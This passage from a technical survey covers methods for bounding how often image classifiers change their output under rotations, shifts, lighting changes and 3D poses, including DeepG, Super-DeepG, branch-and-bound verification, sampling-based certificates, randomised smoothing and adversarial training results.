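| Hair colour | 1.9 to 5.0% |
| Size of the nose | 4.8 to 9.7% |
| Eyes closed or opened, or glasses added | 30.3 to 39.7% |

These bounds are much looser than those of Mirman and colleagues, with gaps of up to nine percentage points, but they are tight enough to show that the eyes matter most.

### Generated camera images since 2025

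Recent work mostly uses image generators to verify vehicles and robots that steer by camera, and the result is usually a yes-or-no answer. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) join a decoder to a driving network and check regions of the decoder's coordinates. They also check versions trained on images with changed brightness or motion blur. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes a benchmark in which a generator draws a car at a given distance and a second network must estimate that distance correctly over small ranges of the generator's inputs.

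Many generators also take random numbers as input to make their images more varied. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that these numbers have no physical meaning, so a verifier has to allow a wide range of them and checks images that the camera would never record. Their generator draws exactly one image for each physical state, such as a position and speed. This gave bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a generator with random inputs. But such a generator cannot represent a change of lighting at a fixed position.

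*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps some variation but ties it to physical quantities such as lighting. Its generator reproduced unseen frames from a driving simulator more faithfully than earlier generators that had up to 130 times as many parameters.

They also completed an emergency-braking benchmark that uses an older generator. It divides the starting distances, up to 60 metres, and speeds, up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464, whereas the previous best method had left 3,868 undecided. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Since a cell with one failure may also contain safe starting states, the violating share is at most 34.6%. Most of that share is unavoidable for any network, because with the benchmark's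 maximum braking of 7.93 metres per second squared, a car would hit the obstacle from about 31.5% of the starting states even if it braked fully from the first moment.

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their generator matches a real camera. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, such mismatches are common in formal verification and often unavoidable, so people should inspect both the changes a generator has learned and the failures a verifier finds with it.

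## Proved bounds from splitting the range of settings

For rotations, a program can divide the range of angles into short pieces and enclose all the images from each piece in a simpler shape. The enclosing shape is needed because a rotating image follows a curve in pixel space, so the program cannot cut its path into exact intervals as it can for brightness. A verifier, which is a program that proves statements about a network's output for a whole set of inputs, then checks the shape. If the output is the same throughout the shape, it is the same at every angle in that piece.

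### Two lines around each pixel

DeepG, the program of Balunović and colleagues, encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines, both functions of the angle $\varphi$. It finds the lower line in three steps. Their example is again the pixel at (5, 1), for angles from 0 to 45 degrees (about 0.785 radians).

1. **Fit a line to samples.** DeepG computes the pixel's value at a few random angles and finds the line that runs as close below these values as possible on average. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44, and the best line is $1.07-0.90\varphi$.
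2. **Bound the error.** This line is too high at some other angles. At 0 it gives 1.07, which no pixel value can reach, and at 45 degrees it gives 0.36 where the true value is 0.30. To limit the error at every angle, DeepG computes a bound $L$ on how fast the error can change. In an interval of width $w$, the error is at most the error at the midpoint plus $Lw/2$. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the highest limit until that limit is within a chosen tolerance of an error it has actually found. In the example, the error is at most 0.10.
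3. **Shift the line.** Lowering the line by 0.10 gives $0.97-0.90\varphi$, which lies below the pixel's value at every angle in the piece.

The upper line comes from the same steps with the directions reversed.

An older method records only the lowest and highest value of each pixel. These ranges also allow images in which one pixel has turned by 1 degree and its neighbour by 5. DeepG's lines exclude most of these images because they tie every pixel to the same angle. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG proved that an MNIST network was robust on 77% of the digits, while the older method proved this for none.

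The verifier carries similar linear bounds through the network, layer by layer, to get a lower bound on how far the correct class's score exceeds each other class's score. If all these lower bounds are positive, no angle in the piece changes the output. Otherwise the piece is undecided, either because the output changes somewhere in it or because the bounds are too loose.

Looseness in the first steps can greatly reduce the share of certified images, meaning those proved robust over the whole range. For rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5%, reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 raised this share from 54.8% to 96.5%. Using 100 times as many samples and a tolerance 1,000 times smaller added less than two percentage points.

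The network's training matters too. Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in several ways and compared the share of digits they could certify with the share on which at least one of 100 random shifts fooled the network:

| Training | Fooled by a random shift | Certified | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 12.0% | 36.0% |
| Random shifts | 4.0% | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| Random shifts and pixel attacks | 1.0% | 77.0% | 22.0% |

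Balunović and colleagues added pixel attacks to training because the gap between the two lines acts on the network like noise in the pixel values. This reduced the share of fooled digits by only three percentage points but raised the certified share by 30. A higher certified share can therefore mean that a network is easier to analyse rather than that its output changes less often.

### Narrower pieces and faster programs

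DeepG is slow, which limits how finely it can split the range. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) present a faster version, Super-DeepG, in *Certified geometric robustness*. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and they want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

Super-DeepG keeps the three steps but replaces the slow calculations. DeepG runs an optimisation program for every pixel to fit its line. Cohen and colleagues prove that a best line always touches at least one sample. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample as the point of contact, calculates the best slope with a formula, and keeps the best line overall. To bound the error, it divides the piece into many equal intervals at once instead of splitting them one by one. A graphics processor can do both calculations for all pixels in parallel.

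They tested each network on 100 images. The certified shares below are out of all 100, including those that the network misclassifies without any rotation:

| Images | Rotation | Width of each piece | Accuracy without rotation | Certified | Super-DeepG, seconds per image | DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | up to 30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 1.14 | 48.38 |
| MNIST | up to 30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 | 210.72 |
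| CIFAR-10 | up to 10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 7.58 | 2,389.70 |
| TinyImageNet | up to 5° | 0.02° | 59% | 18% | 3.73 | – |

TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and DeepG does not scale to it. In the other three rows, both programs certified the same share. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, because DeepG cannot use a graphics processor and ran on an ordinary processor. The 6-degree test also used 1,000 samples per pixel, against ten in the 1-degree test. With ten samples, Super-DeepG needed 0.13 seconds for the 6-degree pieces and still certified 86%.

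With 1-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified every MNIST digit that the network classifies correctly, so $V=0$ for all 98. The 12 digits it could not certify with 6-degree pieces therefore had no violations. The wide pieces failed because a straight line fits a long stretch of a curve badly. Where the second derivative of a pixel's value is at most $c$, a line through both ends of a piece of width $w$ is off by at most $cw^2/8$. Pieces a sixth as wide reduce this error by a factor of 36. The improvement is smaller at the kinks in the curve, where the source point crosses into a new group of four pixels.

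Another remedy is to fit the curve more closely. Batten and colleagues put several lines below the curve and several above it, and use the tightest one at each angle. With 6-degree pieces on the same MNIST task, this raised the certified share from 86% to 91%. But it requires a slower kind of verifier. Cohen and colleagues could not run it, so they quote the published paper's time of 28.3 seconds per image. Single lines on 1-degree pieces were faster and more successful.

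FGV, the verifier of Yang and colleagues, splits the range into very narrow pieces. For each piece, it bounds each operation in the rotation formula separately and keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each pixel. These bounds are loose but very quick to compute. The gap between them shrinks in proportion to the width of the piece, not its square, so FGV needs many more pieces. Yang and colleagues also train networks specially for this kind of analysis. On one such CIFAR-10 network, FGV used 100,000 pieces of 0.0002 degrees and Super-DeepG used 1,600 pieces of 0.0125 degrees. Both certified about 63% of the images, taking about a second per image. On a specially trained MNIST network, both certified 94%, but FGV took 0.002 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.17.

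FGV does much worse on networks without this training. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table above, it certified at most 23%, compared with Super-DeepG's 65%. Making the pieces ten times narrower increased the time from 44 to 443 seconds per image but certified no more images. Narrower pieces should keep helping in exact arithmetic, so rounding may be preventing further improvement.

### From pieces to a violation volume

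All these papers report the share of images for which every piece passes, a measure of worst-case robustness. The same calculations can also bound the violation volume, much as ApproxLine's weighted boxes do. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of piece $i$ under the reference distribution. Safe pieces contain no violations, so $V$ is at most the total weight of the others. If the verifier can also prove that the output is wrong throughout some pieces, $V$ is at least their total weight:

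$$\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\rho_i\;\le\;V(x)\;\le\;1-\sum_{i\ \text{safe}}\rho_i .$$

Both bounds are sound, and they differ by the total weight of the undecided pieces. For example, suppose we divide the angles from -10 to 10 degrees into 20 equal pieces. The verifier proves 17 of them safe and one wrong throughout, and leaves two undecided. If the angles are uniformly distributed, $V$ is between 5% (1/20) and 15% (3/20).

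Splitting each of the two undecided pieces in half narrows the bounds on $V$. Each half has a weight of 2.5%. If two of the four halves turn out to be safe, one is wrong throughout and one remains undecided, then $V$ is between 7.5% and 10%.

To prove a piece wrong throughout, the verifier has to show that one rival class scores higher than the original class at every angle in it. This is the usual calculation with the two classes swapped. If the network classifies a 7 as a 1 in one half of the piece and as a 2 in the other, neither rival scores higher throughout, and the piece stays undecided until the program splits it. Finding one angle that changes the output does not raise the lower bound, because a single angle has zero length.

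The published scores omit most of this information. The image in the example would count as a failure, and so would an image whose output changes at almost every angle. In Cohen and colleagues' test, the network classifies 74 CIFAR-10 images correctly, and nine of these were not certified. From the published figures alone, the average violation volume of the 74 images could be anywhere from 0 to 12%. If each of the nine had only one unproved piece out of 20, the upper limit would be 0.6%. Testing all the pieces takes longer than stopping at the first failure, but only for images that fail.

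The field's annual competition has the same all-or-nothing scoring. A program gets 10 points for proving a property or finding a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it reaches no verdict (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A program that proves 99% of a range safe and leaves 1% undecided therefore scores zero, which gives developers little reason to report volumes.

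### Splitting only where the answer is undecided

Equal pieces waste effort, since a program gains nothing by splitting a piece that it has already decided. *Branch and bound* methods split only the undecided ones. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use this approach to bound a probability directly. Their program starts with one box that contains the whole range of inputs and with the bounds 0 and 1. It then repeats four steps:

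1. Pick the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Bound the network's output on each of them.
3. If the property holds throughout a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If the property fails throughout, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
4. Cut the remaining boxes in two, along the input where a quick estimate promises the greatest improvement.

The bounds are valid whenever the user stops the program. Boetius and colleagues also prove that the two bounds converge to the true probability if exact ties between outputs have zero probability and the program eventually splits every input. Their fastest rule for choosing where to cut does not guarantee that every input is eventually split, but a version that regularly cuts the longest side does and is about as fast. They do not account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, as a strict proof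 would have to.

One of their tests used networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which have five inputs. They measured the share of the inputs, within a given range, on which each network violates a safety property. The exact values come from an older program on more powerful hardware:

| | Network $N_{4,3}$ | Network $N_{4,9}$ | Network $N_{5,8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
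| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact value | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for the exact value | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

Ten seconds are enough to show that none of the three networks violates the property on more than about 4% of the inputs. In another test, which is closer to measuring a violation volume over two settings, Boetius and colleagues let two of the five inputs vary around a reference point and bounded the probability of each possible output. This took 21 seconds on average.

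Boetius and colleagues did not test any image transformations. Their other experiments concern the fairness of networks that use personal data such as age and education. However, their program should be able to handle rotations if the angle is its input and the rotation is the network's first layer. Super-DeepG already provides such a layer, built on the same software library that Boetius and colleagues use to bound outputs. Brightness and contrast changes would need only simple layers that add, multiply and clip.

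*Preimage methods* also describe where the violations are. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce them, so the violating region is the preimage of the outputs that break the property. Some of these methods build a collection of polytopes (shapes with flat sides) that provably lie inside the preimage. If such a method were applied to the violating region, the total volume of its polytopes would be a sound lower bound on $V$.

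Computing the exact preimage is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) therefore accept a statistical guarantee in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. Their program, RF-ProVe, trains decision trees on sampled inputs and collects boxes that seem to contain only inputs with the desired output. It then draws $n=\ln\delta/\ln R$ new samples from each box and keeps the box only if all have that output. If less than a fraction $R$ of a box's volume has the desired output, this test rejects the box with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For $R=0.99$ and $\delta=0.001$, the test takes 688 samples per box. The boxes it keeps may still contain some inputs with a different output, so their volume is not a proved bound. Marzari and colleagues tested the program on standard verification benchmarks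 and describe it as a general tool for neural networks, with no special treatment of rotation or lighting.

### The cost of two or more parameters

With one parameter, the output changes at isolated points. Once the pieces are narrow enough, only the pieces containing one of these points remain undecided. Halving the gap between the bounds then takes two more runs of the verifier for each point.

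With two parameters, the settings where the output changes form a curve, and with three they form a surface. Suppose we divide each of $d$ parameters into $m$ equal parts, and the verifier can decide every cell that the boundary does not cross. A flat boundary parallel to one side of the range crosses about $m^{d-1}$ of the $m^d$ cells, so about $1/m$ of the range remains undecided. Reducing this to 1% leaves:

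| Parameters | Cells in the full grid | Cells on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | $10^{10}$ |

Branch and bound avoids most of the full grid but must still examine the cells on the boundary. The aircraft networks have five inputs, so halving the gap should take about $2^4=16$ times as long. For the network $N_{4,3}$, 360 times as much computing reduced the gap by a factor of 4.4, close to the predicted $360^{1/4}\approx4.36$. The gap shrank faster for the other two networks, by factors of 5.4 and 16.

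Each extra parameter also increases the computation needed per cell. Super-DeepG divides every cell into $N$ intervals per parameter to bound the error of its lines. With $N=250$, roughly the value in its 1-degree MNIST test, this takes 62,500 evaluations per pixel for two parameters and 15.6 million for three. Cohen and colleagues tested one transformation with two parameters, shifts of up to one pixel horizontally and vertically. They split each direction into steps of 0.2 pixels, giving 100 cells, and certified 98 of 100 MNIST digits in 1.34 seconds each. DeepG took 461 seconds for the same result.

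Balunović and colleagues used DeepG to certify combinations of up to five parameters, but over small ranges. For CIFAR-10, they allowed scaling of up to 1%, rotation of up to 1 degree, a contrast change of up to 1% and a brightness change of up to 0.001, which is about a quarter of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. DeepG certified 54.4% of the images. For MNIST, they allowed up to 5% of scaling, 5 degrees of rotation, a 5% contrast change and a brightness change of 0.01. DeepG certified only 34% of the digits, although a hundred random settings did not fool the network on any digit. The remaining digits may well have tiny or zero violation volumes, but the published result gives no upper bound on those volumes.

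Giving up sound bounds makes it possible to test larger networks and wider ranges. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, a program that searches for the worst combination of rotation, shifts and scaling. It runs the network at the centre of each box of settings and cuts the most promising boxes into thirds. Because it needs only the network's outputs, it also works on vision transformers. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10%, accuracy fell from 74% to 46% at the worst settings it found. A large grid search also gave 46%, and random settings gave 49%. The search with all four parameters took an average of 4.5 seconds per image.

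GeoRobust also estimates how much worse the worst setting could be, assuming that the network's lead never falls faster than the steepest slope found between tested settings. The lead could fall faster between those settings, so the estimate is not a sound bound. Wang, Xu and colleagues nevertheless count an image as verified when the estimated lead stays positive. In one of their experiments, the estimate kept changing as the search found steeper slopes. They prove that the search eventually comes as close as desired to the worst setting, but the number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

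The boxes from such a search provide little information about the violation volume. GeoRobust searches mostly near the worst setting and can leave the rest of the range in large boxes, with only one tested setting in each. To narrow the bounds on $V$, a program would have to split the boxes along the whole boundary of the violating region, including places where the network's lead is only just lost.

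## Random sampling with a statistical guarantee

Splitting the range takes more computation with every added parameter, but random sampling does not. A program draws settings from the reference distribution, runs the network on each transformed image and records the share $\hat V$ of settings at which the output changes. This method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any network. But its results hold only with a stated confidence, because any random sample may be unrepresentative.

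### How many settings to test

Each random setting changes the output with probability $V$, like a toss of a biased coin. For $n$ independent settings, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat V-V|\ge\epsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

For 99% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01, so

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

Keeping the error to at most 0.01 with 99% confidence therefore requires about 26,500 samples. If 1,325 of them (5%) change the output, $V$ is between 4% and 6% with that confidence. Halving the error requires four times as many samples, but raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% requires less than twice as many.

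Fewer samples are enough if the output never changes. If $V$ is 0.001 or more, the probability of $n$ unchanged outputs in a row is at most $0.999^n$, which falls to 1% at

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999}\approx 4{,}600.$$

If none of 4,600 random samples changes the network's output, then $V<0.001$ with 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would require 2.3 million samples for the same conclusion, because it also has to hold for $V$ near one half, where the number of changes varies most.

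Neither formula contains the number of parameters, so the same 26,500 samples are enough for one angle, six combined parameters or a pixel box with 268,203 dimensions. Having few parameters makes grids and splitting practical and the result easier to interpret, but it does not make the estimated fraction more precise.

Often the tester only wants to know whether $V$ is below some limit. The number of samples needed then depends on how close $V$ is to the limit. For a limit of 5% and a 1% risk of error in either direction, a standard formula in *Get Global Guarantees* gives about 340 samples if $V$ is 1% and about 9,300 if $V$ is 4%.

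The same paper warns against the Agresti–Coull interval, a common approximation, when samples are few or $V$ is near 0 or 1. In its example, 2 of 30 samples fail and the limit is 1%. The exact test gives no evidence that $V$ is below the limit, while the approximation puts $V$ above 1.5%. Both results suggest that $V$ is above the limit, although the paper treats them as conflicting. The approximation is too cautious when there are no failures. After 4,600 unchanged outputs, it gives an upper bound of about 0.0014 instead of 0.001.

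These confidence levels apply to one image at a time. Among 500 images tested at 99% confidence, about five conclusions could be wrong. To be 99% confident in all 500 at once, a tester would need about 10,800 unchanged outputs per image instead of 4,600. Estimating the average over a large test set takes much less computation, because one random setting per image is enough. *Get Global Guarantees* recommends this kind of average for pixel changes, which it calls "tower robustness", partly because it needs no tolerance limit.

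### PRoA: sampling until the answer is clear

A tester seldom knows in advance how close $V$ is to the limit, so it is tempting to keep sampling until the result looks clear. Hoeffding's inequality does not allow this, because every look at the results is another chance to stop on a misleading one. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, use a version of the inequality that holds at every sample size at once. Their program tests whether $V$ is below 5%:

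1. Compute the class probabilities for the original image, and let $d$ be half the gap between the top two.
2. Draw a batch of random settings and find the share at which no class probability changes by $d$ or more. The label cannot change at these settings, because the leading class loses less than $d$ and every rival gains less than $d$.
3. Compute the margin of error for all $n$ samples so far, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of a wrong conclusion:

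$$\epsilon(n)=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\ln(24/\delta)/1.8}{n}}.$$

4. Certify the image if the stable share minus $\epsilon(n)$ is at least 95%, and reject it if the share plus $\epsilon(n)$ is below 95%. Otherwise draw another batch, up to a maximum number of samples.

This flexibility requires many more samples. With $\delta=10^{-4}$, the formula requires about 3,800 even for an image whose output never changes, whereas an exact test with a fixed sample size would need only 180. Most of the difference comes from the Hoeffding-type margin, which does not account for how little the count varies when $V$ is near zero.

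Zhang and colleagues tested rotation, shifts, scaling, blurring and changes in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. For random rotations of up to 35 degrees, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was right 76.8% of the time, but the program certified only 32.0% of 1,000 images at 99.99% confidence. For brightness and contrast changes of up to 30%, the program certified 84.1%. In a separate test of 500 images with a limit of 10,000 samples each, it certified 434, rejected 52 and left 14 undecided.

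The program also works on large networks. On 500 ImageNet photographs under rotation, it certified 54% for a ResNet-50 and 41% for a vision transformer. Under blurring, the transformer had the higher share, at 30% compared with 17% for the ResNet-50. Checking a photograph under rotation on the ResNet-50 took an average of 5,820 samples and 16 seconds.

### CC-Cert: bounds far below one in the number of samples

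*CC-Cert* uses the size of each change in the class probabilities, not just whether it exceeds $d$. If $Z$ is the largest change in any class probability at a random setting, the Chernoff–Cramér bound says that for every positive $t$,

$$V(x)\le\Pr[Z\ge d]\le\frac{\mathbb E\big[e^{tZ}\big]}{e^{td}},$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over all settings. If $Z$ usually stays far below $d$, a suitable $t$ makes the right-hand side extremely small.

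The true average is unknown, so the program estimates it from 200 random settings, tries 500 values of $t$ and keeps the smallest bound. It does this 30 times, takes the largest of the 30 results and divides it by 0.9 for safety. This takes 6,000 runs of the network per image.

According to the paper's theorem, if the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ is about as large as its mean, the probability that the estimate is too low is below $3^{-30}$, or about $5\times10^{-15}$. But the samples cannot confirm this assumption. Suppose that a transformation has no effect except on 0.01% of its range, where it flips the label. There is a 55% chance that all 6,000 samples would miss that part, in which case the program would report a bound of practically zero. The theorem also assumes that $t$ is fixed, while the program chooses it after seeing the samples.

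For 500 CIFAR-10 images and rotations of up to 10 degrees, the program gave a bound below $10^{-4}$ for 71.0% of the images and below $10^{-10}$ for 64.6%. The network classified 73.4% of the images correctly at all 20 tested angles. The bound was looser for contrast changes of up to 40%, where the corresponding figures were 69.6%, 62.4% and 91.6%. On MNIST, with rotations of up to 50 degrees, training on rotated digits raised the share of images with a bound below $10^{-4}$ from 16.4% to 97.6%.

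*CC-Cert* points out that a method that only counts failures needs at least 10,000 samples for a bound of $10^{-4}$. At 99% confidence, it needs about 46,000. CC-Cert needs fewer because it extrapolates from the changes it sampled to larger ones it did not. The extrapolation is plausible if the class probabilities vary smoothly over the range, but a bound of $10^{-10}$ from 6,000 samples is much weaker evidence than an equally small sound bound.

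### Violations too rare to sample

Showing that $V$ is small is much easier than measuring how small it is. For a standard error of a tenth of $V$, plain sampling needs about $100/V$ samples, which is 100 million if $V$ is one in a million. Multilevel splitting, the method that Webb and colleagues used on pixel boxes, replaces this rare event with a series of common ones. Let $s$ be the lead of the strongest rival class over the original class, which is negative as long as the output stays the same. For rising levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$, with $L_0=-\infty$,

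$$V=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big[s\ge L_k\,\big|\,s\ge L_{k-1}\big].$$

About a tenth of the samples reach each new level, so estimating a probability of one in a million takes only six levels. The program moves each copy of a surviving sample in 1,000 small random steps and undoes any step that takes the copy back below the level.

On the car-collision network, splitting also found violations of the eight properties for which ten billion plain samples had found none. Splitting took about 3 seconds per run and plain sampling took 3 minutes, but plain sampling always used all ten billion samples, far more than the common violations required. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps per level, splitting needs about ten million evaluations of the network for each level after the first. By a rough calculation, it beats plain sampling only if $V$ is below about one in 100,000.

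Most of the violation volumes for rotation, shifts and brightness in earlier sections are far larger, so plain sampling is the better choice for them. Even when $V$ is tiny, testing every distinct image may take less computation. Measuring MobileNet's 0.004% share under small shears to within a tenth of its value would take about 2.5 million random samples, while VeriVis tested all 250,000 distinct images.

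Webb and colleagues did not test splitting on rotations, where a network's error has many separate peaks. If the samples that reach a level gather around a peak that never leads to a violation, the program can miss a narrow violating region elsewhere.

### Smoothing certifies a different classifier

Randomised smoothing also runs a network on random transformations, but for another purpose. It builds a new classifier $g$ that outputs the label the original network gives most often, much like the voting that Engstrom and colleagues tried. Fischer, Baader and Vechev, in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, draw the settings from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the most common label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label at most $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same label at every setting within a distance of

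$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With $\sigma=30$ degrees, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 38 degrees. The original network may give a different label at a tenth of the random angles, yet $g$ has no violations within 38 degrees. The certificate therefore says nothing about the violation volume of the original network, and $g$ has to run that network many times for each prediction.

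The formula assumes that two rotations in a row equal one larger rotation, but interpolation makes this slightly false. Fischer and colleagues therefore also add random pixel noise to make the classifier insensitive to the interpolation error. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, they report a certified accuracy of 73% for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Half of the certificates cover the full 30 degrees, but a quarter reach only about 12 degrees or less. They estimate the largest interpolation error from ten random angles instead of bounding it over the whole range, so for these photographs the guarantee formally covers only random rotations.

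*TSS* closes this gap. For rotation, its smoothed classifier adds noise only to the pixels. The program certifies the classifier at many sampled angles and proves that the image at every angle in between is close enough to a sampled one for the certificate to cover it. At 99.9% confidence per image, it certified 30.4% of ImageNet photographs for every rotation of up to 30 degrees. An ordinary network still classified 37.0% of the photographs correctly under the strongest attack in the same test, so smoothing provided a guarantee here but not higher accuracy.

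### Training that lowers the violation volume

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used sampling to compare 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. They found that *adversarial training*, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. The following results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform random noise of up to the stated amount added to each pixel value. The averages cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

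| Training | Accuracy without noise | Average $V$, noise up to 0.03 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 2.4% | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Random noise, with more weight on the largest errors | 89.9% | 1.3% | 12.3% | 31.7% |
| Pixel attacks | 83.8% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Leaving out misclassified images favours adversarial training. If they are counted as errors, the adversarially trained network is right about 84% of the time under noise of up to 0.03, while the network trained on random noise is right 93% of the time. The adversarially trained network becomes the more accurate of the two only when the noise reaches somewhere between 0.08 and 0.1. A hybrid method that looks for attacks surrounded by other violations did slightly better than plain adversarial training on both accuracy and $V$, but took about five times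 as long.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods aimed at probabilistic robustness. Their comparison of noise types covers uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, all added to the pixels, so it doesn't show that adversarial training helps against rotation. The PRoA experiments included an attack-trained CIFAR-10 network and give some direct evidence:

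| Transformation | Ordinary: right at random settings | Ordinary: certified $V<5\%$ | Attack-trained: right at random settings | Attack-trained: certified $V<5\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, up to 35° | 76.8% | 32.0% | 74.5% | 15.4% |
| Shifts, up to 30% | 89.6% | 79.4% | 79.3% | 61.7% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 30% | 92.7% | 84.1% | 73.9% | 35.7% |
| Blurring | 18.1% | 3.4% | 42.9% | 18.8% |

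The attack-trained network did better only under blurring. Part of its disadvantage comes from its lower accuracy on unchanged images, 83.9%, and random rotations reduced its accuracy by fewer percentage points than the ordinary network's. Networks with low confidence also do worse on PRoA's test, because a small gap between the top two classes makes $d$ small. But the attack-trained network's accuracy at the worst rotation on a grid, which confidence does not affect, was also lower, at 16.5% against 26.9%. These results agree with those of Engstrom and colleagues for rotations and shifts.

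*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, in a simple artificial task, robustness to small changes in every pixel conflicts with robustness to small shifts and rotations. Each image has one highly informative pixel and many weakly informative ones. A classifier that relies on the highly informative pixel can withstand small changes to every pixel, but a small shift or rotation can hide that pixel among the others. A classifier that ignores every position that pixel could move to can withstand shifts and rotations, but it has to rely on the weakly informative pixels, which small changes can overwhelm.

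## Poses of three-dimensional objects

When an object turns, surfaces come into view that an earlier photograph did not record. If a bus photographed from the front turns by 90 degrees, its front is hidden and its side appears, so rotating the photograph cannot produce the new view. Experiments on poses therefore need a three-dimensional model of the object and a *renderer*, a program that draws the model as a camera would see it. The researcher knows what the object is, so the usual measure is $E$, the share of settings at which the network's label is wrong.

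Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, estimated this share for 30 objects. They bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 most realistic, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest included a traffic light, a park bench and an umbrella. Their main network was Inception-v3, which Pei and colleagues had also tested. It classified 83% of ordinary views correctly, with the objects upright, turned in steps of 30 degrees and shown at three distances.

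They then varied the object's horizontal position, vertical position and distance, along with three angles. *Yaw* turns an object about the vertical axis, as when a car rounds a corner. *Pitch* raises or lowers its front, and *roll* tips it sideways. They drew each angle uniformly from the full circle. For every object, they rendered a million random poses in each of three lighting conditions, against a plain grey background.

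The network labelled the median object correctly in 3.09% of the poses. The jeep had the lowest accuracy, at 0.29%, and the umbrella the highest, at 49.88%. The abstract's claim that networks misclassify 97% of the pose space refers to the median object. The 30 published accuracies have a mean of 7.1%, so $E$ averages about 93%. With three million samples per object, the sampling error is negligible. The main uncertainty is whether the single 3D model used for each class is typical of that class.

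Switching between bright, medium and dark lighting changed accuracy by at most 2.29 percentage points for the median object. Alcorn and colleagues correctly conclude that accuracy is low in any light, but that change is large relative to an accuracy of 3.09%.

### One parameter at a time

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues also picked 100 random poses that the network had labelled correctly. They redrew one parameter 100 times over its full range and kept the other five fixed. The medians were:

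| Parameter varied | Failure rate | Smallest change that fooled the network |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

All six error rates are below 97%, so a correct pose tends to have other correct poses that differ from it in only one parameter. Each rate also depends on the values of the five parameters held fixed. Changing yaw caused errors 69% of the time here but only about 17% of the time in the check with upright objects, because random correct poses include many tilted ones. The smallest changes found to cause errors are upper limits, since 100 random angles are 3.6 degrees apart on average and the search could miss a smaller change that also causes an error.

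Gradient search worked better for three-dimensional poses than for two-dimensional rotations and shifts. Alcorn and colleagues tried to make the network output one chosen wrong label by starting from the best of 300 random poses and taking small steps along an estimated gradient. In the median case, this succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with 78% for random search alone.

### Other networks and retraining

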